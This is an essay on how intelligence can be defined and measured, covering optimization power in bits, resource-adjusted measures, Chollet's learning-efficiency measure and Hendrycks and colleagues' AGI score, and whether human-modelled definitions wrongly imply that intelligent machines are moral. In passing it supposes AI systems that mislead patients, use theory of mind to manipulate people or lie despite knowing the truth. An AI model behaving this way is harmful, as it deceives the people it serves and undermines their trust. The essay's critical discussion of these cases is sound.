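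To put a number on the size of the target, list the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's preferences. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, including that one, and divide by the number of possible outcomes. Then take the negative base-2 logarithm:

OP(x) = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as x ÷ all possible outcomes).

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent achieves the fourth best. Four outcomes, including that one, are at least as good, so the fraction of outcomes at least as good is 4/1,024, or 1/256. The score is 8 bits because 256 is 2⁸. The best outcome would score 10 bits, an outcome halfway down the list would score 1 bit, and the worst would score 0. Each extra bit halves the fraction, so an agent with 20 bits of optimization power can achieve an outcome in about the top millionth.

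A good result may be luck, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which compares several proposals, scores an action by the number of bits it would produce on average. An action with an even chance of leading to the fourth-best outcome or the worst one scores 4 bits. An average of about 1.4 bits is hardly evidence of an agent, because picking one of the 1,024 outcomes at random would score that much. You would have a one in two chance of scoring at least 1 bit, a one in four chance of scoring at least 2, and so on.

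In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a follow-up from October 2008, Yudkowsky offered the number as a gold standard for judging cruder methods, much as Legg and Hutter offered their own measure. He did not expect anyone to calculate the number outside small, formal problems.

### What the number depends on

The same outcome gets a different score if we credit the agent with different preferences. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that we could explain any behaviour as the optimization of something unless we limit which preferences are plausible. Suppose you toss a coin 30 times and record the sequence. If you say that the coin wanted that exact sequence, it has achieved the best of 2³⁰ outcomes and scores 30 bits.

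Yudkowsky answered that attributing preferences to a system is justified only if it makes predictions shorter or better. Specifying the sequence the coin supposedly wanted takes 30 bits, the same as writing down the results, so assuming a preference saves nothing. Assuming that the chess computer Deep Blue prefers to win helps a great deal, because an opponent can easily predict that it will win but can hardly predict its moves. There must also be no simpler description that predicts equally well. If a coin always lands heads, "it wants to land heads" adds nothing to "it always lands heads".

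This answer seems right, but it does not guarantee that a ranking exists. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we cannot rank the three. Lara Foster, a commenter on *Optimization*, suggested that people often have circular preferences like these. Her example is a man who lives on the street, works for years to become secure, finds security boring and wishes he were back on the street. Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, replied that the man made these judgments at different times and in different circumstances, so they need not be circular. Even so, anyone scoring the man's life would have to decide which of his rankings to use.

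The score also depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. In the earlier example, the agent achieved the fourth best of 1,024 outcomes. Suppose we notice that each of the best four comes in 64 versions, which the agent likes equally, while the other 1,020 have only one version each. There are now 1,276 outcomes, and 256 of them are at least as good as the result. The score falls from 8 bits to 2.3, although neither the agent nor the world has changed. If there are infinitely many outcomes, such as all the places where a ball could come to rest on a lawn, counting doesn't work, and someone has to choose a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each region of possible outcomes gets. Universal intelligence similarly requires someone to choose a reference machine, and neither choice can be justified by the mathematics that depends on it.

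One natural way to make that decision is to weight each outcome by how likely it was to happen anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls these probabilities the default distribution, and the formula becomes

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x happens by default).

If all 1,024 outcomes are equally likely by default, the agent still scores 8 bits. But if there was already a 50% chance of getting one of the four best, it scores only 1 bit. We give people credit in the same way. A doctor whose patient recovers from a cold gets less credit than one whose patient recovers from rabies.

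A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that this makes optimization depend on what the observer knows. Someone who knew everything about an agent would never be surprised by its success, and so would never count anything as an optimizer. Someone replied in the same discussion that we should ask how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were there. This answers the objection only if we can say what would happen without the agent, which is often unclear. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in January. If the boiler would otherwise have stayed off, the thermostat has achieved something very unlikely, but if the owner would have switched the boiler on by hand, it has achieved almost nothing.

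Another comment there gives the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. To reflect this, the default distribution must make tacos rarer in deserts, so whoever writes it down must already know which things are hard to get where. The commenter concluded that finding the right default is "the entire problem, basically". The same commenter imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. One produces the world that the agent likes best out of all possible worlds, and the other produces a taco, so pressing the first scores far higher. This is a serious objection if bits are supposed to measure skill, but not if they are supposed to measure how far the result departs from what would have happened, because the first button does make a far bigger difference.

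### Beyond a ranking

Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of the outcomes. An agent that achieves the second best of three outcomes scores 0.6 bits, whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats this as a defect and looks for a measure based on utilities, numbers that represent how good each outcome is.

One commenter on the post questioned the need for such a measure, arguing that natural selection moves things up a ranking without any information about how far apart the steps are, and that an agent needs utilities only when it has to choose between risks. For example, if five outcomes are ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best, the ranking alone isn't enough to determine whether a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D is better than a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E.

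Utilities have an arbitrary scale, as temperatures do in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, doesn't change the preferences they describe, so it shouldn't change a measure of optimization either. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a measure that first subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every utility. The score then depends on what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Changing the scale doesn't affect this share, but adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can. The measure also fails on the three-outcome case that motivated it. The worst outcome's utility becomes zero, so all the expected utility comes from the other two outcomes, and the second best scores 0 bits however good it is.

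The post also examines a proposal by the researcher John Wentworth. He turns utilities into probabilities by making an outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, so one more unit of utility makes an outcome twice as probable. In an efficient code, each doubling of an outcome's probability shortens its description by one bit, so an agent that maximises its expected utility also minimises the expected length of the description. This equivalence doesn't provide a useful measure of optimization, because the number of bits depends on how the utilities are scaled. Three extra units of utility count as 3 bits, but if we write the same preferences with all the numbers doubled, they count as 6. The post ends without a measure that meets its own requirements.

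*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* proposes a measure that doesn't depend on preferences, the mutual information between an agent's possible actions and the future states of the world. Roughly, this is how much you would learn about the future by finding out what the agent does now. If an agent is equally likely to press any of eight buttons and each has a different result, the mutual information is 3 bits. If all eight buttons do the same thing, it is 0. The post adds that only an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions can have a high value, but this is doubtful. Mutual information measures how much an agent can affect the future, not whether it can bring about the outcomes it wants, so a toddler in the control room of a power station could have a high value without predicting any of the consequences.

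### Why divide by resources?

None of the outcome-based versions count the resources used to reach the outcome. Tim Tyler, another commenter on *Optimization*, observed that if the time taken and the number of attempts don't matter, the best method is usually exhaustive search. A program that tries all 1,024 outcomes and keeps the best one gets the full 10 bits. So does a thief who opens a combination lock by trying every number, though nobody would consider that a sign of great intelligence.

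Muehlhauser and Salamon defined intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* explains why by comparing two agents that are about equally good at getting what they want, though one needs far more resources. They have the same optimization power, but the one that uses fewer resources seems to be optimizing more intelligently.

Yudkowsky had suggested the same division in 2008, and summed up his view of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" means that the agent can succeed at many different kinds of task. He included "efficient" partly because of evolution, which produced butterflies, something human engineers still can't build. Judged by results alone, natural selection would be more intelligent than any engineer, but it took billions of years and whole ecosystems to get those results, whereas engineers use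 far less time and material. Yudkowsky also recalled a senior AI researcher who proposed measuring a machine's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought these should count against the machine's intelligence rather than towards it, because they are resources it uses to get its results.

Suppose the agent that achieved the fourth best of 1,024 outcomes searched blindly, drawing outcomes at random with replacement until it hit one of the best four. One draw in 256 succeeds, so it would need 256 draws on average, and its 8 bits of optimization power would come to 8/256, or about 0.03 bits per draw. A planner that can rule out most outcomes without examining them might need only 10 evaluations, or 0.8 bits per evaluation. By this measure, the planner is about 26 times as intelligent as the blind searcher, and it should rank higher.

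### Where the division fails

Now suppose another agent makes a single evaluation and achieves an outcome just inside the better half. This trivial success earns 1 bit for one evaluation, a score of 1.0, which is higher than the planner's. An agent that picks one outcome at random and stops averages about 1.4 bits for its single draw, so by this definition it is more intelligent than the planner because it stopped immediately.

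The cause is that the formula divides a logarithm by a plain count. Each extra bit of optimization doubles the number of draws that a blind search needs, so the ratio falls as the target gets smaller:

| Target | Blind draws needed on average | Bits per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 bits | 16 | 0.25 |
| 8 bits | 256 | 0.03 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 0.01 |

The searcher uses the same mindless method in every row, yet its "intelligence" drops by a factor of about 50 from the easiest target to the hardest.

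Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by resources made little sense. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another post from October 2008, Yudkowsky agreed that it was "a very naive method". He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are the same, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. There is good reason to think so, because the second mind uses only twice as many calculations to reach an outcome about a trillion times as rare.

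He fell back on a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This is much safer than a ratio. The planner ranks above the blind searcher because it gets the same result from 10 evaluations instead of 256. It does not rank below the agent that stopped after one evaluation, because the two used different numbers of evaluations. To compare them, we would have to find out what the planner can do with one evaluation, or what the other agent can do with ten. Many pairs of agents therefore have no ranking, since one may do better when resources are scarce and the other when they are plentiful.

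Hanson himself proposed comparing such pairs using what economists call a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task varies with each of its inputs. Suppose one program scores 8 bits with ten evaluations and never improves, while another scores 3 bits with ten and 20 bits with a thousand. A single ratio would hide this difference, but the two curves show which program to choose for a given number of evaluations. They also show how each program's score would change with more computing power, which is often what we want to know about an AI system.

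Yudkowsky doubted that production functions could provide a general measure of intelligence. An economist can add up different inputs by using market prices, but whoever sets those prices may set them badly. If a mind would rather have two more processors than one more unit of memory, we can't tell whether memory is worth less to it or whether it uses memory badly. Outputs raise a similar problem. Two cars are worth about twice as much as one, but two copies of the same essay are worth about as much as one copy, so it is hard to say how much an essayist has produced. These are good reasons not to expect a single number for intelligence, but they don't count against drawing the curves for one task and one kind of input at a time.

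In a footnote, MIRI admits that optimization power divided by resources is "still pretty vague". It suggests making the definition more precise by fixing a standard range of preferences and environments, weighted toward the ones that matter to us, and adding a penalty for resource use. For example, we care more about whether an AI can do science than whether it can paint abstract art, and more about what it can do in our solar system than inside a black hole. MIRI also defends working with vague definitions, arguing that the lack of a precise definition of "self-driving car" did not much hinder the people who built them. This is a fair reason to start discussing intelligence without a precise definition, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two systems is more intelligent.

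### Legg's objection, and how his measure differs

Another possible repair is to count how many blind draws each evaluation replaced. The planner replaced 256 draws with 10 evaluations, a ratio of about 26. The agent with the trivial success replaced 2 draws with one evaluation, a ratio of 2, and the blind searcher's ratio is 1. This puts the three in a sensible order. But the repair assumes that blind search is a good guide to how hard a problem is, and Shane Legg had already attacked that assumption in the comments on *Optimization*.

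Legg pointed out that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the space has a simple structure, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the structure is missing or misleading. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave a mathematical example that we can picture as a machine with ten dials, each with 1,024 positions, and a display that shows how far the whole setting is from the correct one. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, so finding the correct one scores 100 bits, and a blind search would need about 10³⁰ draws. Yet a child could find it by turning one dial at a time for as long as the distance keeps falling. With a hundred dials, the job would take longer but be no harder, and the child would score 1,000 bits.

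Yudkowsky replied that we should distinguish how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into the solution and how much intelligence the solver uses. To a good enough programmer, writing Deep Blue might be as easy as writing a program that generates the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, …), but the finished program would play chess just as well. We should therefore compare Deep Blue with Kasparov, whom it beat, rather than compare its programmers' effort with Kasparov's.

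Legg was not satisfied, because Yudkowsky had offered the number of bits as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", yet a simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. Legg was right. Yudkowsky's distinction is also correct, but by making it he effectively conceded that the bits describe the result, and that a simple mind can produce an improbable result when the problem is favorable enough.

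A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* made the same point with two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see the pattern immediately, and that it would be the harder one for a mind that had to guess whole strings and was told only "right" or "wrong". That is true, but seeing the pattern is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, and the count of bits leaves it out.

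These examples also show how optimization power differs from universal intelligence. The two are easy to confuse because MIRI calls Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm distinguish optimization power from Legg's formal measure in the footnotes to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). Optimization power scores a result by how rare it is, according to a ranking we attribute to the agent. Universal intelligence scores the agent's overall behavior by its expected reward, with rewards set by the environment. The child with the ten dials scores 100 bits, but in Legg and Hutter's formula the same success counts for at most 1, however many dials there are, and is then multiplied by the weight of that one environment.

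Yudkowsky himself brought his definition closer to Legg and Hutter's. In his replies to Legg, he said that he would call something an optimization process only if it reached the same goal from different starting points and under different conditions. His term "cross-domain" extends this to different kinds of task. An agent that meets both requirements is close to one that can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Measuring such an agent requires deciding, as Legg and Hutter did, how much each environment should count.

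### Chollet: efficiency at learning

Yudkowsky gave Deep Blue credit for its chess, but François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, would give most of the credit to its engineers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objected to scoring skill itself, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill at a given task by building in knowledge by hand or supplying enormous amounts of training data. In the extreme case, a program that stored the best reply to every possible chess position would play perfectly. It would count as intelligent only if looking up moves in a table did, and it would be helpless if someone changed the rules.

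Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. For a single task, the core of his formula is

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

*Priors* are whatever the system had before training that helps with the task, and *experience* is the relevant information it received during training. *Generalization difficulty* is how much of the solution the system still has to work out after training. Chollet defines all three by program length, as Legg and Hutter did with complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. The full formula averages over many tasks and gives more weight to skills that people value more.

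Suppose two programs learn a new card game equally well, and the generalization difficulty is 0.6 for both. One has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other has priors of 0.5 and needs experience of 0.7, so it scores 0.6/(0.5 + 0.7) = 0.5. The two programs would do equally well on a test of playing strength, but on Chollet's measure the first is four times as intelligent.

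This formula also divides by something like resources, but it is less vulnerable to trivial successes. Chollet compares systems that have reached a set level of skill, so an agent can't raise its score by giving up early. An easy task also adds little to the score, because its generalization difficulty is low. But priors are hard to measure. People are born with many of them from evolution, including some grasp of objects, numbers and other agents' goals. Chollet therefore designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles meant to require only such basic knowledge, so that people and machines start with roughly the same priors.

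Chollet's objection to measuring skill is convincing if the aim is to predict how a system will cope with something new. A machine that needed a million practice games to learn chess will probably be slow to pick up a game that nobody has played before. The objection is less convincing if the aim is to judge what a system can do now. A program trained on every chemistry paper ever written, with vastly more practice than any student needs, might score badly on Chollet's measure and still design the same compound as the best chemist in the world.

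### Are the rich more intelligent?

Hanson also objected that Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't make clear what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, since they too help people achieve otherwise unlikely outcomes. For example, a billionaire could probably get a house on one particular cliff when a cleverer person with no money could not.

A commenter on *Optimization* objected that, by Yudkowsky's account, cutting off a man's limbs would immediately make him much less intelligent. The objection would succeed if intelligence were simply optimization power, but Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate the two. He said that losing his limbs would make the man less powerful, and that if the man could still shape the world to his wishes without them, he must be very intelligent.

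Dividing by resources captures this idea only roughly. Another commenter described two identical computers running identical software, both locked underground on the Moon. Only one has enough energy within reach to get itself out. It would be very odd to call one more intelligent than the other. But the computer that escapes uses more energy and also achieves more, so its ratio of achievement to resources may differ from the other's.

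A better answer is to imagine the agents trading places. If the stranded computer would have escaped given the other's energy supply, the two are equally intelligent. We can also ask what the billionaire's penniless neighbour would do with the same fortune. Legg and Hutter's measure makes this kind of comparison automatically, because every agent faces the same environments, which include money, energy supplies and the agent's own body.

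Trading places works only if we can separate the agent from its resources, which is harder for machines than for people. Extra processors could be like a larger bank account or like a larger brain. An AI system that doubles its hardware and gets only slightly better results has become less intelligent if we count the processors as resources and divide by them, but more intelligent if we count them as part of the agent. We do not usually rate people as less intelligent for having big brains, and someone who wants to know what the system could do should count the processors as part of it. An engineer who wants to know which of two programs is better designed should run both on the same hardware.

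The starting date also matters, because wealth can be a result as well as a means. A woman who turns $100 into a fortune has steered events a long way toward what she wanted, while the son who inherits it has not. If we start the comparison on the day he inherits, we count the fortune she made as one of his resources.

Among people, power often has little to do with individual cleverness. *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* gives the example of Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the legitimacy of the government that gives him his authority, not because his brain is the most effective optimizer on Earth. This is a good reason not to assume that a very intelligent machine would be powerful, since it might also need people to trust or obey it. But human examples cover only a narrow range of intelligence. Yudkowsky remarked that studies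 of what human IQ is worth in the market all compare people with other people, not with chimpanzees, which nobody would pay much to run a hedge fund.

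## Does a definition modelled on humans make human traits true by definition?

Nearly everything we know about high intelligence comes from watching other people, so it is natural to define the word by what people are like. The complaint against doing so is that it settles questions about machines before anyone has looked at one. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, come close to this complaint when they warn that the word "intelligence" has connotations that don't fit machines. They don't present it as a problem of truth by definition, so the following argument is a reconstruction:

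1. "Intelligent" means "thinking as humans do".
2. Thinking as humans do includes being conscious, curious and concerned about right and wrong.
3. An intelligent machine will therefore be conscious, curious and moral.
4. Somebody might build a machine that outperforms people at science, business and war without being conscious, curious or moral. It would not be a counterexample, because on this definition it would not be intelligent.
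5. So "an intelligent machine will be moral" gives us no information about whether anyone will build that machine, or about what it would do.
6. But people who ask what intelligent machines will be like want to know about that machine too, perhaps more than about any other.

If the definition of intelligence includes human morality, an intelligent machine will be moral by definition. The harm comes when someone calls a machine intelligent by one standard and draws conclusions from the word by another. For example, a hospital might buy a system that diagnoses patients better than its doctors do. The manager calls it intelligent because of its diagnoses, reasons that intelligent things care about people, and stops checking whether it misleads anyone. But on the human-modelled definition, she could not know that the system was intelligent until she had checked whether it cared about people.

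The premise that human thinking includes moral concern is the easiest to dispute. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, point out that people with psychopathy can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well without feeling motivated to follow them. Someone who models intelligence on human thought can accept this and leave moral concern out of the definition.

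*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes a view, often held by cognitive scientists and neuroscientists, that genuine intelligence must replicate human-like processes, including consciousness and real understanding. On this view, "an intelligent machine will be conscious" is true by definition. Its supporters can fairly reply that they are only explaining what deserves to be called intelligent, but then they can't also offer the sentence as a prediction.

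### Ruling machines out by definition

A definition modelled on humans can also make "no machine can be intelligent" trivially true. If thinking as humans do means thinking with a living human brain, no machine qualifies, whatever it can do. Descartes made a claim that evidence could count against, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. He allowed that a machine might produce particular words in response to particular stimuli, but argued that it could not arrange words appropriately across all the situations that people can respond to. Chatbots are now strong evidence against his claim, but nothing they do could refute the claim about brains, because it is true by definition.

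People can get the same result less obviously by reserving the word "intelligence" for whatever machines can't do yet. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) recalls that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wanted machines to solve problems "now reserved for humans". In 1956, this phrase referred to a fixed set of problems, including playing chess well. If we instead take "now" to mean the present day, each problem leaves the set as soon as a machine solves it, so the set never includes anything machines can do.

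In November 2025, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard described a similar pattern in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. He cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines gain an ability that once seemed uniquely human. People treated chess as a sign of thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and then gave it less weight. When the language model GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, it received little news coverage. A friend of Béchard's suggested that most people in 1995 would have considered today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman.

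Some of these revisions made sense. Many people had assumed that anything able to play chess like a grandmaster could also do many other things. Deep Blue proved them wrong, which was a good reason to stop using chess as a test of intelligence. A revision is suspect when the only reason for it is that a machine passed the old test.

The simplest protection is to write the standard down in advance, and a lot of money may now depend on doing so. Béchard reports that under an agreement Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend partly on when OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. An independent expert panel must verify any announcement that OpenAI has achieved it. The panel will need a definition, because different wordings can move the date by decades. Antikythera's *Evolutionary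 Transition* suggests that one could make a principled case for dating AGI to the 1940s, when researchers built the first models that learned to predict sequences.

### Expecting good traits from intelligent machines

Few people would define intelligence to include honesty, but many expect the two to go together. Muehlhauser and Helm cite psychological studies in which laypeople associated intelligence with being clever, creative and analytically skilled, but also with being self-confident, energetic and careful, and with not being dishonest, apathetic or unreliable. These associations vary between cultures. Chinese concepts of intelligence tend to include modesty and perseverance, while African concepts tend to emphasise social competence.

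Muehlhauser and Helm suspect that the affect heuristic, the habit of drawing conclusions from one's feelings, explains part of this pattern. People feel good about intelligence, so they expect intelligent people to have other good traits.

Expecting intelligent people to have a trait doesn't make it part of the definition of intelligence, just as someone who expects tall people to be good at basketball doesn't mean "good at basketball" by "tall". These studies therefore explain why human-modelled definitions seem natural, but they don't show that laypeople have adopted one. Some experts did, however. Fourteen leading investigators gave their views in the *Journal of Educational Psychology* in 1921, and some of their definitions included non-intellectual qualities such as perseverance, according to a reference article from EBSCO, a publisher of research databases. If intelligence is defined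 to include perseverance, then it is true by definition that intelligent people persevere, and research can't discover it.

In nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total, Myers and Everett tested whether people expect intelligent machines to be moral. In one study, UK participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, described as extremely high or very low in intelligence, or as high or low in morality. Participants expected both Tom and OmegaAI to be more moral when described as highly intelligent.

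In a later study, Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent is working towards. They also split morality into *moral competence*, which meant knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and justifying actions, and *moral motivation*, which meant caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. High intelligence raised participants' ratings of both, but it raised ratings of competence much more. When other participants read that an agent's intelligence had suddenly increased, their ratings of its moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and by 0.56 for the human.

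We can reasonably expect a more intelligent machine to know more about morality. A good con artist, for example, has to know what people consider fair. But if we know only that the machine is better at reaching its goals, we have much less reason to expect it to care more about morality.

These participants were given a goal-based definition and still inferred good motives, so adopting such a definition will not by itself stop people from making that inference. In a pilot study, people who read experts' optimistic predictions about AI's future intelligence expected AI to be more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

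### Hall's argument from crime

Experts can make the same inference. Muehlhauser and Helm cite the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that machines may be more moral than we are. As partial evidence, Hall says in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, that criminality has a strong negative correlation with IQ in humans. He adds that almost all career criminals are poor as well as less intelligent.

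Hall warned that an AI without a conscience would be a "superhuman psychopath", and thought it almost certain that someone would build one. So he was not defining intelligence to include morality, because a superhumanly intelligent psychopath would then be a contradiction.

He mistakenly extended a correlation among people to machines. As Muehlhauser and Helm reply, machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and social systems that might explain the correlation. For example, clever people may commit fewer crimes because they can earn more from legal work, or clever criminals may be better at not getting caught. The first explanation doesn't apply to a machine that has no need to earn a living. We can't expect the correlation to hold for machines until we know what causes it in people and whether the same cause applies to machines.

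People still reason this way. *Solace*, a web page about superintelligence, moves from the claim that exceptionally gifted children care deeply about justice to the claim that language models care about our wellbeing. Even if the claim about the children is right, it is weak evidence about machines for the same reason.

Hall's better argument does not depend on the correlation. He claimed that lying, cheating and stealing benefit an agent only in the very short term, and that smarter agents are more likely to understand this. An AI might also live forever, and would then have to hide a crime indefinitely. These reasons could apply to a machine, but only as long as honesty benefits it. Hall noted that AIs may differ in ability far more than people do, which could remove the pressure to cooperate.

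He also argued that a far more productive AI would still gain by trading with us, because of what economists call comparative advantage. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. You can still save half an hour a day by trading twelve of your widgets for eight of his doohickeys. This shows that trading is better than making everything yourself, but not that it is better than taking Joe's doohickeys.

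### The case for starting from people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper bases its definition on people because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. This is a good reason, since educated adults run laboratories and governments, which shows that their abilities are enough for such work.

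But one example can't show which of its features are necessary. Hall makes the point with birds, the natural example of heavier-than-air flight. Birds have muscles, bones and feathers, yet engineers built working aeroplanes with far fewer moving parts.

Tests built on human abilities also have the advantage of being concrete. Anyone can ask a system to reverse a list of numbers and see whether it does, whereas nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues specify a large collection of such tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and let people grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. If two graders disagree, they can identify the task they disagree about.

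*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* gives a different reason for looking inside the system: a definition based only on performance gives engineers no guidance about what to build. That is true, but the guidance can come from a separate theory of how intelligence works, such as Newell and Simon's theory of symbol systems.

### How Hendrycks and colleagues score a system

The tasks come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Researchers in this tradition give many people many different tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. For example, if people who remember lists well also tend to remember stories well, the two skills may belong to one broader ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the theory's three levels: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly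 all major IQ tests now follow the theory.

Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten broad abilities from it and give each one 10% of the total score:

| Ability | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around flights and a meeting |
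| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Name many uses for a pencil, without making up facts in other answers |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat shape that does not fold into a cube |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same |
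| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds |

The ten points are split among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction (working out a rule from examples) is worth up to four points, deduction up to two, theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) up to two, and planning and adapting to unstated rules one each. A system that solves everything scores 100% and counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, 57%.

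A full score is harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it represents a person who has mastered every area they test, not just someone with a college degree. A blind professor would lose most of the points for visual processing, but nobody would conclude from this that she lacked general intelligence.

The weights are also open to dispute. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the score treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scores 90% on speed gets nine points for it even if it can't store new memories. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage gets the same total, 90%, as one with nine points out of ten in everything. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example themselves, call the missing memory storage a form of amnesia, and recommend reporting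 the ten separate scores along with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* builds on the fact that an extreme weakness in one area usually impairs a person as a whole, and proposes extending this principle to machines. But whether it applies to them is an empirical question. For example, a machine with no memory of its own might manage well with a good database.

A human test also may not measure the same thing in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that standardising a test for people makes the procedure repeatable but does not establish that the test remains valid for artificial systems. Remembering twelve digits is hard for people, and a psychologist can learn something about a person's working memory by testing it. A pocket calculator can store twelve digits, but we learn nothing about its reasoning from that. Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test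 programs, which were useless for almost anything else, show that this is a practical problem.

### Does a list of abilities escape the charge?

The ten abilities include no moral traits, so the definition does not imply that AGI will be moral. Hendrycks and colleagues do count cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) as part of common sense and theory of mind as part of reasoning, but a system could have both of these social skills and use them to manipulate people. They also test whether a system avoids making up facts, which measures accuracy rather than honesty, since a system that knows the truth can still lie. The definition does not require consciousness either.

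Some claims do become true by definition. For example, an AGI with a full score can recognise rhythms and remember what a user told it yesterday. These claims are harmless, because a grader has to check both abilities before giving the score, and someone who knows the definition will not mistake either for a forecast.

The human model has more influence on how Hendrycks and colleagues treat substitutes for human abilities. They want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have, not just whether it can manage without them. Developers often compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a huge amount of text to read each time, or for its unreliable recall by letting it search for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of general ability.

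Their reasons are mostly practical. Rereading everything is inefficient and expensive, and doesn't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. A supporter of a goal-based definition can accept these reasons as evidence that the workaround gets poor results. But if an engineer made the workaround cheap and reliable, that supporter would have no objection left, while someone who insisted on human-like memory would still mark the system down. That seems wrong if the purpose is to judge what the system can do, since we don't usually care whether an accountant remembers last year's figures or looks them up.

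The objection that the definition excludes some capable machines still has some force. Hendrycks and colleagues address it by separately defining several dangerous kinds of AI, including one that can engineer and produce pandemic pathogens and one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they state that these may arrive before or after AGI. A machine could therefore fail the memory tests and still help to start a pandemic. Concluding that dangerous AI is far off because AGI is far off would be the hospital manager's mistake in reverse, because it treats a missing human ability as evidence of safety.

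### The reverse charge

Every definition makes something true by definition. In *Defining Intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) propose matching definitions for people and AI, based on the maximal capacity to complete novel goals. These definitions avoid building in human traits, but they make it true by definition that an intelligent system can complete novel goals.

Muehlhauser and Helm's own alternative also makes some claims true by definition. They replace "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer" so that readers will not expect modesty or honesty. They write that such a machine will simply be very capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are. If its goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, it will be very good at that. Neither claim could be false, because a machine that was bad at achieving its goals would not be a superoptimizer. Likewise,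 "a superintelligence is wise" could not be false on Bostrom's 1998 definition.

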